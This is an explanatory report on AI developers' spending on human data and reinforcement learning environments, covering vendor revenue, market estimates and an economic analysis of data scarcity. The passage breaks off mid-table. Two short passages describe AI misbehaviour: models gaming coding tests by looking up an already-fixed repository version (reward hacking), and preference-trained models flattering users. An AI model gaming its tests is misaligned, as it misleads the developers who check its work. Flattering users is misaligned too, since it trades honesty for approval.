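# What AI companies' spending on human data and training environments says about the data bottleneck

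## What do AI companies buy from data and environment vendors?

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and complete tasks. These stages need worked answers, judgements of quality, and exercises whose results can be checked, which the open web mostly lacks. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce some of this material themselves and buy much more from specialist vendors. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, counts data as one of three ingredients of an AI model, alongside computing power and algorithms, and estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on such vendors.

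AI companies buy two broad kinds of product from these vendors, human data and reinforcement learning environments. Human data is training or test material that people make or judge for an AI developer. When those people have professional knowledge, as lawyers, doctors and engineers do, the work is called expert annotation. Reinforcement learning environments, the newer product, are simulated settings, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model practises tasks.

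### Reinforcement learning on graded tasks

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training reinforces the better ones. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, and they describe the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The model receives a prompt, for example an instruction to fix a bug in a program, and a set of actions it can take, such as running code, opening files or clicking buttons.
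2. It makes many attempts at the same prompt. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A grader scores each attempt. Usually the grader is automatic: a software test, or a second language model that marks the result against a list of criteria.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

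The update works only if the attempts differ in score. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and a fraction *p* of the attempts succeed, so the average score is *p*. Common algorithms compare each attempt with the others on the same task. In the simplest version, a success gets a push of 1 − *p* and a failure a push of −*p*. If two of sixteen attempts succeed, *p* is 0.125, so each success is pushed up by 0.875 and each failure is pushed down by 0.125. If all sixteen fail or all sixteen succeed, every score equals the average and every push is zero, so the model learns nothing from the computing the developer paid for.

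Buyers therefore care a good deal about how difficult tasks are. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data firm Mercor, similarly said in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that the model should ideally fail on a single try but succeed once or twice in sixteen. If the model never passes, the task may be impossible, so a cautious buyer will want to know that a second person solved it without seeing the answer.

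A task that helped train one model may therefore be useless for training its successor, because the successor always passes it. Jerry Wu runs Halluminate, a startup that builds environments for financial work. He estimates that the complexity of its products must roughly double every six to eight months for them to stay useful, according to Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*. Wu has an obvious interest in customers believing this, and the exact rate is a guess, but it follows from the arithmetic above that any developer whose models are improving needs a continuing supply of harder tasks. That does not establish that people have to write them, and most of the disagreement about the spending is over whether they do.

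### What the products look like

The simplest product is a ranked pair of answers. A chatbot writes two replies to, say, a question about a drug's side effects, and an annotator with medical training marks the better one. The developer trains a second model on many such choices to predict which replies people will prefer, then uses its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. ChatGPT got its conversational fluency this way. But preferences are a crude signal. As The Verge reported in *Feeding the machine* in December 2025, models trained on them tend to pick up superficial tricks, such as telling users that they have made an excellent point.

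A model can learn from an expert's worked solution by imitating it, without trial and error. The contractor writes out the whole solution and explains the steps. Mathematics is the classic example. Developers sometimes buy existing material instead of commissioning it. Visely, a British education company, approached OpenAI around the start of 2024 about building an AI tutor, and OpenAI ended up buying its maths content, according to one of Visely's founders (Shao 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). The problems came with answers, so researchers could also use them to check a model's work.

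Most professional work has no answer key, so marking it requires a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In a medical benchmark that OpenAI released, one prompt concerns an unresponsive neighbour, and a model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that refining a single rubric can easily take ten hours or more. Rubrics are hard to write, Foody explains, because one for a slide deck has to allow for perhaps ten different good decks and catch dozens of possible mistakes.

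A single project may combine several of these products. A contractor using the pseudonym Katya joined a Mercor project on which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Every task took hours. Katya's account comes from *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

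Coding tasks can be graded automatically. A typical task consists of a repository (a project's files and their history of changes), frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail, and an instruction to repair it. The grader runs the tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the builders of the SWE-rebench benchmark checked that a task was sound: at least one test must fail before the known fix, all the failing tests must pass after it, and nothing that worked before may break. Even so, a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may look up a later version of the repository in which a programmer has already fixed the bug. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes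 many rounds of revision.

The most elaborate product is a copy of a business application. A vendor might build a working imitation of Excel with hundreds of tasks. In one, the model has to make a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Foody divides such an environment into apps (the imitation software), worlds (the emails, files and messages of an imaginary company) and tasks. For a legal environment that Mercor published, lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on their past work and outlined a data room of documents to go with it. AI models did much of the work of filling in the documents. The model being trained had to find one oil company's maximum liability compared with another's under a particular statute.

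Some vendors start from real records. The Paris startup Ooak licenses emails, chats and project files from companies with 50 to 500 employees, replaces names with consistent substitutes, and rebuilds the workflows as environments. Its chief executive gives the example of an inventory order that Ooak can link to records of whether the goods reached the warehouse (Shao). The files already contain the outcome, so nobody has to invent a marking scheme for that part.

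Some of these goods last longer than others. Kourabi and Patel note that developers buy an imitation website once and reuse it for later models. The tasks inside it lose their usefulness sooner. A year's spending therefore covers both lasting goods and goods that get used up, and the totals that vendors announce do not separate the two.

### Who sells, who buys, and on what terms

The large data firms have different origins. Scale AI became known for labelling images for self-driving cars. Surge AI, which the data scientist Edwin Chen founded and financed, marketed itself on quality and grew by supplying ratings of chatbot answers. Turing was a staffing agency until OpenAI approached it in 2022. Mercor began in 2023 as an automated recruiter of overseas engineers. Handshake was a job network for students, and it entered the data business in 2025 because it already had millions of graduates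 on its platform.

Specialist environment builders are younger and much smaller. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Mechanize focuses on software engineering tasks and says its goal is to automate all work. Fleet is among those that build imitations of workplace platforms. Unlike most, Prime Intellect publishes its environments openly, through a hub that it hopes will become the standard place to find them.

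The two groups increasingly overlap. According to Shao, Scale wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data projects involved RL environments, and in July Mercor agreed to buy Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces. Barber and Denain found that developers were moving more of the work in-house to avoid the vendors' margins and keep their training priorities private.

A few developers account for most of the demand. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, a Chinese-language account of a company financial document. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer developers such as Thinking Machines Lab. Chinese developers also buy from these vendors. Kourabi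 and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes plans for an Asian office that would seek Chinese developers as clients. A smaller group of buyers, such as the legal software firm Harvey, adapts existing models to one trade.

Foody describes three ways of buying. Most often the customer chooses a type of task and pays per task, at prices from tens to thousands of dollars, and a large developer may order 50,000 tasks a month. Smaller developers tend to buy ready-made datasets that Mercor sells to several customers. A few hire the experts by the hour and organise the work themselves. Two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain estimated that exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times the non-exclusive price. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes a variant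 in which the developer designs the environments itself and sends vendors a specification to fill.

Buying habits differ between developers. Anthropic has tried many startups and is often a new vendor's first customer; Kourabi and Patel suspect that it wants many vendors to compete so that prices fall. Stephanie Palazzolo reported for The Information that a central data team handles the vendors at OpenAI, while individual teams or researchers at some other developers sign their own contracts. Google DeepMind's research teams also make their own purchases.

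Contracts are short, often a quarter at a time, and work can stop without warning. Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She never learned whose model it was for, because managers spoke only of "the client". The whole trade is secretive because a request for a certain kind of data reveals where a developer thinks its model is weak. When Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, rival developers pulled their work from Scale for that reason, although several later came back. Outsiders therefore learn about this market mostly from vendors' announcements and leaks.

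### Bottleneck severity and the two readings

When Barber and Denain's interviewees say that quality control is the bottleneck, they mean that it limits how many tasks a vendor can deliver. A stricter notion is useful for AI progress as a whole. Bottleneck severity is how much AI progress would slow if the supply of one input stopped growing while the others continued to grow. For example, developers might get only as many new expert-written tasks each month as they get today, while their computing power, research staff and algorithms went on improving as before. The data bottleneck would be severe if progress then slowed drastically, and mild if progress hardly changed, perhaps because models had begun to write good tasks for themselves. It could be mild even if developers had previously spent heavily on data.

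Observers draw two opposite conclusions from this spending. The first is that automation has not relieved the scarcity of human data. AI systems have become far more capable, yet their makers pay more than ever for people to write and check training material, which would be odd if the systems could do that work themselves. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told The Verge that on current trends high-quality human data in each separate field will be the main bottleneck on AI progress. Developers would then have to buy new data for every kind of work they wanted to automate, and keep buying as the work changed. Foody, who sells such data, agrees and says that skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

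The other conclusion is that the spending is temporary. According to Kang, developers hope that the need for human data will shrink as models improve, until people are no longer needed. Models may generalise well enough to need fewer examples of each kind of work, or they may take over writing and grading tasks. Palazzolo also expects the startups' success to end soon, but because little protects them from competitors. Competition could ruin many vendors without making data less scarce, so their collapse would not by itself settle the dispute.

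The answer matters for forecasts of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI. Such systems could speed up progress only as far as the remaining inputs allowed. If people must still write and check the training tasks for each new skill, their working hours would limit the speedup, but that limit disappears if AI systems can make this material themselves.

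## How much has been spent since 2024, and what drove the growth?

AI companies do not disclose what they spend on human data and environments, so the evidence is limited to scattered figures for individual vendors. Those figures show very fast growth. In 2024 the two largest vendors, Scale and Surge, each took in roughly $1 billion, while Mercor was still small and Handshake had not yet entered the market. By mid-2026 Mercor's sales were running at $2 billion a year and Handshake's at nearly $1 billion. But these numbers measure different things, and part of the growth came from changes in who was buying and selling.

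### Vendor revenue from 2024 to 2026

Booked revenue is what a vendor earned over a stated period. A run rate, which vendors usually call annualized revenue, is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Some published figures are plans, and others are estimates by outsiders.

Almost all of these figures are gross revenue, which is everything customers pay, including the part the vendor passes on to its contractors. SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025) pointed this out when Mercor's growth first drew attention. Zeff, in *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, reported Mercor's reply that audit firms recommend the practice and that Surge and Scale follow it too.

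| Vendor | Date | Revenue | Kind of figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | 2024 | $870 million | booked, as reported | *Feeding the machine* |
| Scale | 2024 | over $1.4 billion | estimate | Kourabi and Patel |
| Scale | 2025 | $2 billion | plan | *Feeding the machine* |
| Surge | 2024 | over $1 billion | booked, as reported | *Feeding the machine* |
| Surge | January 2026 | close to $1 billion | estimate of run rate | Kourabi and Patel |
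| Mercor | end of 2024 | about $50 million | run rate | press reports |
| Mercor | March 2025 | $100 million | run rate | SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor | September 2025 | $450–500 million | run rate | SiliconANGLE; *Feeding the machine* |
| Mercor | 2025 | about $360 million | booked, worked out from the 2026 figure | The Information |
| Mercor | January–June 2026 | $614 million | booked | The Information |
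| Mercor | June 2026 | $2 billion | run rate | 茄子 |
| Mercor | end of 2026 | $2.8 billion | plan for run rate | 茄子 |
| Handshake | about mid-2025 | $5–10 million | run rate | The Information |
| Handshake | November 2025 | over $150 million | run rate | *Feeding the machine* |
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | run rate | The Information |
| Handshake | about mid-2026 | nearly $1 billion | run rate | The Information |
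| Micro1 | July 2025 | $100 million | run rate | *Feeding the machine* |
| Fleet | late 2025 | $1 million | run rate | The Information |
| Fleet | 2026 | over $60 million | run rate | The Information |
| Ooak | 2026 | over $100 million | run rate | Shao |

The two figures for Scale in 2024 differ by about 60%, even though Scale is the best-known firm in the industry and the year ended long ago. The other figures in the table deserve at least as much doubt.

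Plans are even weaker evidence. Scale told The Verge that its data and applications businesses were each bringing in nine figures, or less than $1 billion each. Both would have had to be near the top of that range for the company to reach $2 billion in 2025. Scale also missed its revenue and profit targets in an earlier year, according to Palazzolo.

Handshake's reported run rate almost quadrupled between November 2025 and January 2026, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The Information says its figures are gross, while the November figure could be what Handshake keeps after paying contractors. Vendors also don't all calculate run rates the same way. Fleet multiplies its last quarter's revenue by four, so its $60 million run rate represents about $15 million earned in three months.

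If both of its figures are right, Surge hardly grew in 2025, while its younger rivals Mercor and Handshake grew many times over. The specialist environment builders remain small. Fleet and Ooak's combined sales rate is less than a tenth of Mercor's. However, Mercor and Scale also sell environments and do not publish how much of their revenue comes from them.

Little data is available for the period after the summer of 2026. When Mercor announced new funding in November, the latest run rate reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) was still the one for June. Whether the company is on track for its $2.8 billion is unknown.

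### What Mercor's $2 billion means

Mercor is the only vendor whose financial documents have reached the press. The Information saw them in July 2026, and 茄子 and 周 (2026, *揭秘Mercor*) gave fuller summaries in Chinese. All three accounts rely on the same leak, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the documents, but the figures are detailed enough to analyze.

| Measure | Amount | How to get it |
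| --- | --- | --- |
| Run rate in June 2026 | $2 billion | June's revenue × 12 |
| Revenue in June alone | about $167 million | $2 billion ÷ 12 |
| Booked revenue, January–June | $614 million | from the documents |
| Part paid by model developers | about $559 million | 91% of $614 million |
| Part paid out to contractors | about $409 million | two thirds of $614 million |
| Left after contractor pay | about $205 million | one third of $614 million |

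Mercor booked $614 million in the first half of the year, while six months at its June rate of $2 billion a year would have brought in $1 billion. Some gap is unavoidable when sales are rising, because the earlier months are smaller, but this one is wider than steady growth would produce. According to 茄子, the June rate was about double the rate at the start of the year, and a smooth doubling would have brought in more than $700 million over the six months. Excluding June's $167 million, the other five months averaged about $89 million, a run rate of a little over $1 billion a year.

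So sales probably stayed fairly flat for much of the half-year and then jumped. A security breach in March may have held them back, because Meta suspended its work with Mercor afterwards. Dina (2026) treats Meta as a lost customer in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, and 茄子 wrote in late July that the work had not resumed. Multiplying June's sales by twelve assumes that the jump was permanent, and there is little reason to expect that in a market of quarterly contracts. Even if Mercor meets its target for the end of the year, it will book roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, less than the annual rate it announced in June.

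Mercor's 2025 revenue also fell short of the figure it had advertised. The Information reports that the $614 million was 70% more than Mercor earned in all of 2025, which puts 2025 at about $360 million, about 30% below the $500 million the company advertised that September. (茄子 describes the 70% as growth over the same months of 2025, but that would mean Mercor booked $360 million in a half-year when its run rate in March was $100 million.)

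The $559 million is the most useful number in the table for estimating what AI developers spend, because it covers an actual period and excludes customers who do not build models. The estimate should use a gross figure because developers pay for both the contractors' wages and the vendor's margin. The $205 million is more useful to investors in Mercor.

Gross revenue can still overstate the growth in human work. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If those costs are nearly all contractor pay, Mercor paid contractors about $264 million in 2025 and $409 million in the first half of 2026, an increase of 55%, while its revenue rose 70%.

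### Totals for the industry

*Feeding the machine*, by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field in The Verge, is the source of the most quoted estimate for the whole market: over $10 billion in 2025, with the vast majority coming from about five companies. The figure is based on rough estimates from investors and industry insiders, and Dzieza and Field warn that no good statistics exist.

The Verge's $10 billion total is hard to reach by adding up vendors' revenue. If Scale reached its planned $2 billion in 2025 and Surge earned $1.5 billion, both generous assumptions, then adding Mercor's $360 million and perhaps $150 million for Handshake and Micro1 together gives about $4 billion. The remaining $6 billion would have to come from firms with no published figures, such as Turing, Invisible and Labelbox, from work that developers do themselves, or from a broader definition of data. Hovde's estimate of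 roughly $1 billion a year for each leading developer gives about $5 billion for five of them, half of The Verge's total. The evidence for 2025 doesn't allow much more precision than a range of $4 billion to $10 billion.

Adding up vendors' revenue also counts some money twice, because vendors hire one another. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, and established data firms later came to Handshake looking for experts. When a developer pays Scale and Scale pays Mercor, both vendors can record the payment as gross revenue. After the engineers complained about missing pay from Scale, Mercor's CEO, Brendan Foody, decided to work with developers directly. Developers could then hire the same engineers through Mercor alone, which raised Mercor's revenue without adding any work.

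Estimates for environments alone are even further apart. In 2025 the press reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them. Wing, a venture capital firm, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (January 2026) that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and thought it was still the largest buyer. Wing expected developers' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic had been spending $90 million a year, a fivefold increase would bring that to $450 million, less than half the sum its leaders reportedly discussed.

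The two reports need not conflict. Executives were discussing a ceiling on future spending, while Wing was estimating contracts already signed, and the larger sum may include tasks that experts write through the big human data firms. But vendors' revenue fits Wing's estimate better. A billion dollars a year would be about seventeen times the 2026 run rate of Fleet, one of the better-known specialists. OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites at about $20,000 each, according to Kourabi and Patel, which would total between $2 million and $20 million. Wing also invests in startups and wants others to believe in this market, so it has no reason to understate the market's size. Its lower figure is therefore more credible for 2025, and the billion-dollar figure should not be counted as money spent.

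### Growth from other causes than scarcity

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025 and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Rival developers then moved work from Scale to other vendors. Demand at Handshake tripled overnight, and Turing and Labelbox also reported a rush. SiliconANGLE suggests that these customers contributed to Mercor's rise from $100 million in March to more than $450 million in September. Newcomers' growth in those months is a poor guide to total spending, because much of it was money that used to go to Scale.

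Customers switching away from Scale can explain only part of this growth. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the run rates of Mercor and Handshake rose by about $2.9 billion combined. Scale's entire 2024 revenue was $1.4 billion on the highest estimate, and part of that came from Meta and from government contracts. Even if all of it had moved to these two firms, it would cover only about half of their growth. Scale also kept major customers. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were still buying from it in September 2025, and it told The Verge that its data business had grown every month since the deal. The switch therefore mattered a great deal to growth in the second half of 2025 but little to the doubling of Mercor's run rate in 2026.

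Spending can also grow because new developers start buying data. Mercor's customers include Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which are trying to catch up with the leaders and need material that OpenAI or Anthropic may have bought long before. Vendors earn more if ten companies each buy a set of spreadsheet tasks than if three do, even if the tasks are no scarcer. It is hard to tell from vendors' customer lists how much of this has happened. Fortune (2026) reported Foody's claim in July that all of the "Mag Seven", the seven giant American technology companies, were Mercor customers except Tesla. That would include Meta, whose work with Mercor was on hold at the time.

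Chinese developers are the best-documented new source of demand. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate covers all kinds of data, with no separate figure for environments. It would be about 5% of the market using The Verge's $10 billion figure, and a larger share if the market is smaller.

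Very little of this reaches Mercor. Foody confirmed in early December 2026 that the company has Chinese customers but said they account for less than 1% of revenue (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). At a run rate of $2 billion, that is under $20 million. Foody was answering public criticism over sales to China from the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale, and so had a motive to give a small number. But if both figures are about right, nearly all of the $500 million goes to other vendors. Mercor's revenue from China could still grow, since the company plans to open its Asian office in 2027. Older firms have also turned to Chinese customers, out of need. Palazzolo describes how developers have cut their spending on data from time to time, and how the Australian firm Appen responded by serving more Chinese model builders.

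Businesses that do not build foundation models account for a small part of the spending so far. They are among the customers that supplied the remaining 9% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $55 million. Mercor's fundraising material names the payments company Ramp, the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank Citi. Mercor expects such customers to overtake the model developers within a few years, and Riley reports that it raised its November funding largely to pursue them. If that happens, Mercor's total revenue will no longer be a guide to what AI developers need, because a bank that pays to have an AI agent tested on its own procedures is buying something close to consulting.

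Testing also makes up an unknown share of what the developers themselves buy. Developers use evaluations to find their models' weaknesses. They may want people to write evaluations even if they no longer need people to write training tasks, because a test is of little use if the developer cannot trust the answers. Scale sells evaluations partly in the hope that customers will discover a weakness and then buy the data to fix it, its head of research, Bing Liu, told The Verge. Mercor builds a custom benchmark for each business customer and then offers training based on the results. Vendors do not report revenue from testing and training data separately, so some of the apparent demand for training data is demand for testing.

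Developers' budgets for nearly everything else, especially computing, grew over the same years, and a company with far more money to spend will buy more data even if data has become no harder to get. A large increase remains after subtracting all of this. Model developers accounted for about $559 million of Mercor's revenue in six months, about 50% more than its revenue from all customers in 2025. Edwin Chen of Surge told The Verge that developers still buy the older kinds of data as they add rubrics and environments, and called the kinds "almost complementary". Chen has an interest in saying so because he sells all of them, but the Mercor documents also suggest this.

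### Spending that vendor revenue leaves out

The largest omission is work that developers do themselves, since the wages they pay for it don't appear in any vendor's revenue. OpenAI is building its own human data team to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, according to Kourabi and Patel, and already processes contractors' work through a private platform, Feather. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it was founded.

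Hiring experts directly instead of through a vendor can make spending seem to fall when the amount of work hasn't changed. Say a developer pays a vendor $100 for expert annotation, and the vendor, with Mercor's margins, pays $67 of it to the experts. If the developer hires the same experts directly for the same hours and pay, vendor revenue falls by $100 and the developer's payroll rises by $67, plus the cost of recruiting and managing them. A drop in vendors' sales would therefore be poor evidence that AI systems had taken over the work, unless the developers' own data teams were shrinking too.

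Google has less need to buy some of this material because it owns Sheets, Docs and Gmail and can observe how hundreds of millions of people use them, whereas its competitors pay for imitations. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has kept Google from making much use of this advantage so far. Users of coding tools also produce much the same data that developers otherwise order from vendors. Cursor's maker has said this about its own users, and The Verge mentions reports that OpenAI and xAI were interested in buying the company. Software firms such as Notion and Cursor were also building their own environments by January 2026, according to Wing.

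Some purchases of training data are recorded as company acquisitions. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups mainly for their private code repositories, which can be turned into coding tasks. The money goes to the failed company's shareholders.

Investors also bear part of the cost. Kourabi and Patel note that a crowded field of vendors attracts venture capital, which in effect subsidizes the developers' purchases. If a startup spends $3 million on engineers to build an environment and sells it for $2 million, vendor revenue includes only the $2 million. Revenue can therefore understate what the material costs to produce, perhaps significantly among the specialists, where dozens of young firms are competing for a handful of customers.

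Vendor revenue also includes money unrelated to training data. Scale earns a large part of its income from applications and government work. This unrelated revenue is easier to see than the omissions, and probably smaller, but it means the total is not a strict lower bound on developers' spending either.

### Valuations and takeovers

The largest sums in news about this industry are company valuations. A valuation is the price per share in a sale multiplied by the company's total number of shares. In November 2026, investors bought $750 million of Mercor shares at a valuation of $20 billion, which gave them less than 4% of the company. Riley says that part of the money went to employees selling their own shares, and that Mercor has not disclosed how much. None of the $750 million is spending on data, although Mercor says it will use some of the new money to build more environments.

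Investors pay these prices for the profits they expect later, so valuations are some evidence of how long the spending will last. In October 2025 Mercor was worth $10 billion, about twenty times its run rate at the time. At $20 billion, it was worth less than ten times its June 2026 run rate. This is weak evidence, because the multiple can be expected to fall as a company grows, and higher interest in other AI stocks may have contributed. But investors were paying half as much for each dollar of Mercor's sales as a year earlier, which doesn't suggest that they had become more confident the sales would last.

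Fleet's investors were discussing a valuation of about $750 million when its annualized sales were just over $60 million. That was more than seven times its valuation in the previous round, about 12 times its annualized sales, and about 50 times its sales in the latest quarter.

Takeovers pose a further problem because the buyer may want something other than the product. In August 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was in talks over a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee. Mechanize had raised $9.1 million earlier that year at a valuation of $500 million.

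Google hired Mechanize's team instead of buying the company, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which follows a later Business Insider report from September. The co-founder Tamay Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers moved there too. Mechanize continues to operate under a new chief executive. The only price IT之家 mentions is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks, and it doesn't report what Google paid.

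The recruits work mainly on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and IT之家 presents the deal as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Google was paying for people who knew how to build this material. What they now make for Google will not appear in any vendor's sales, so the deal could reduce measured spending on environments even though it looks like an increase. Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of its share in Scale is a bigger example of the same problem. It exceeds The Verge's estimate of the industry's total data spending in 2025, so including it would more than double that total without adding any rubrics or tasks.

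Expectations for this industry have been badly wrong before. In August 2020 the stock market valued Appen at more than $4.3 billion, when, as now, data annotation seemed sure to grow along with AI. By December 2025 the company was worth less than $130 million. About 80% of its revenue had come from five customers (Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon).

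## What can spending on an input reveal about how scarce it is?

Even by cautious estimates, AI developers spend far more on data than they did in 2024, but that alone does not show that data has become scarcer. Buyers spend more on an input when it becomes hard to get, but they may also spend more when it becomes cheap and they find new uses for it. Economists have faced the same ambiguity with oil, computers and labour, and their methods show which other facts would resolve it.

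### Price, quantity and the value of the last unit

Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so the same increase in spending can occur when an input becomes scarcer or more plentiful. Suppose a developer spends $10 million one year on 10,000 spreadsheet tasks at $1,000 each, and $40 million the next year. The price may have risen to $4,000 because few people can write tasks hard enough for the developer's newer model, in which case it gets the same 10,000 tasks. Or the price may have halved to $500 because vendors now build tasks with AI tools, in which case it gets 80,000.

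An input's share of spending can also fall as its use spreads. Computing is the standard example. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that people now carry 100 million times more transistors in their pockets than in the early 1970s, yet computing's share of GDP has fallen because prices fell faster than use grew. The smaller share doesn't mean that computers matter less.

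Price is also a limited measure because it reflects only the value of the last unit bought. A developer keeps buying tasks until one more is worth only what it costs. Suppose the first 1,000 spreadsheet tasks teach a model the basics and are worth $50,000 each to the developer, while the next 9,000 add polish worth $1,000 each. At a price of $1,000, it buys all 10,000 and spends $10 million. If it could buy only 9,000, it would lose $1 million in value, but if it could buy none, it would lose $59 million, nearly six times what it spent.

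The price of a task matches the value to a developer of the last task it buys only if the developer can buy as many as it likes at that price. Barber and Denain's interviewees described vendors who could not deliver more good tasks because checking them took so long. A developer buying from such vendors would pay more than the current price for another good task, so its spending understates how scarce the tasks are.

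Data is also unusual because using it does not use it up, so a vendor can sell the same dataset to ten developers, and each developer may pay much less than the dataset is worth to them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) write in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that the value to each buyer falls as more rivals get access, which is why exclusive deals cost more. A low price for shared data may therefore mean only that many customers split the cost of making it.

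### How the cost share depends on substitution

Developers' budgets have grown for nearly everything, so it makes sense to compare spending on data with spending on other inputs. Data's cost share is the fraction of a developer's total spending that goes to data. Whether a rise in that share is a sign of scarcity depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another. Data and compute (computing power) are good substitutes if a developer short of expert-written tasks can have models write new ones, or can get more learning out of each old task by running more attempts, but poor substitutes if extra compute achieves little without fresh material.

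Economists often describe such a relationship with a constant-elasticity production function. For a model's capability Y, a quantity of data D and a quantity of compute C, it is

Y = [a·D^r + (1 − a)·C^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily training relies on data, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When data becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, the developer buys about σ% more data for each unit of compute. When σ = 1, the formula simplifies to Y = D^a · C^(1 − a). The ratio of the two inputs' cost shares follows in a few steps.

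1. A developer gets the most capability from its budget when the last dollar spent on data adds as much as the last dollar spent on compute. If one added more, the developer would gain by moving money towards it.
2. In this function, one more unit of data adds [a/(1 − a)] × (D/C)^(−1/σ) times as much as one more unit of compute. At the best mix, that number equals the price of data divided by the price of compute, P_D/P_C.
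3. Solving for the quantities gives D/C = [a/(1 − a)]^σ × (P_D/P_C)^(−σ).
4. Multiplying both sides by the price ratio turns quantities into spending: spending on data ÷ spending on compute = [a/(1 − a)]^σ × (P_D/P_C)^(1 − σ).

The exponent 1 − σ in the last line is positive when σ is below 1, so cheaper data lowers data's share, and negative when σ is above 1, so cheaper data raises the share.

Suppose data makes up 5% of a developer's costs and compute the other 95%. Now suppose the price of data falls by 90% while the price of compute stays the same.

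| Elasticity σ | Data bought per unit of compute | Data spending : compute spending | Data's share of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 3 times as much | 1 : 60 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | about 1 : 2 | 34% |

If the elasticity of substitution between data and compute is 2, a huge increase in data's share of spending results from data becoming cheaper. If it is 0.5, the share rises only if data becomes more expensive, and a tenfold price increase would take the ratio of data to compute spending from 1:19 to about 1:6. A rising share therefore points to growing scarcity if data and compute are poor substitutes, and to growing abundance if they are good ones.

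Total spending is even more ambiguous. Suppose the developer with an elasticity of 0.5, whose data share falls to 1.6% when data gets cheaper, also increases its total budget from $1 billion to $4 billion. Its spending on data rises from $50 million to about $65 million. A journalist would correctly report growing demand for human data, even though the price had collapsed and data made up a smaller share of the budget.

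Data's share can also change even when prices don't, because *a* depends on the training method. When developers turned to reinforcement learning on graded tasks, tasks became more useful to them, which amounts to a larger *a*. That would raise data's share even if tasks were no harder to obtain than before. Spending grew as developers made this change, so some of the growth probably reflects the new method.

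### Removing most of the data

The elasticity matters even more for the damage a shortage would do. Keep the 5% share, and now suppose that 90% of the data disappears while the compute stays. Measured against the starting point, capability becomes

[0.05 × 0.1^r + 0.95]^(1/r)

With σ = 0.5, r is −1, so 0.1^r is 10 and the bracket is 1.45. Capability therefore falls to 1/1.45, or 69%, of its old level. Data's share is 5% in every row of the next table.

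| Elasticity σ | Loss when 90% of data disappears | Growth in capability when compute grows 10 times and data not at all | Growth when compute grows 100 times and data not at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
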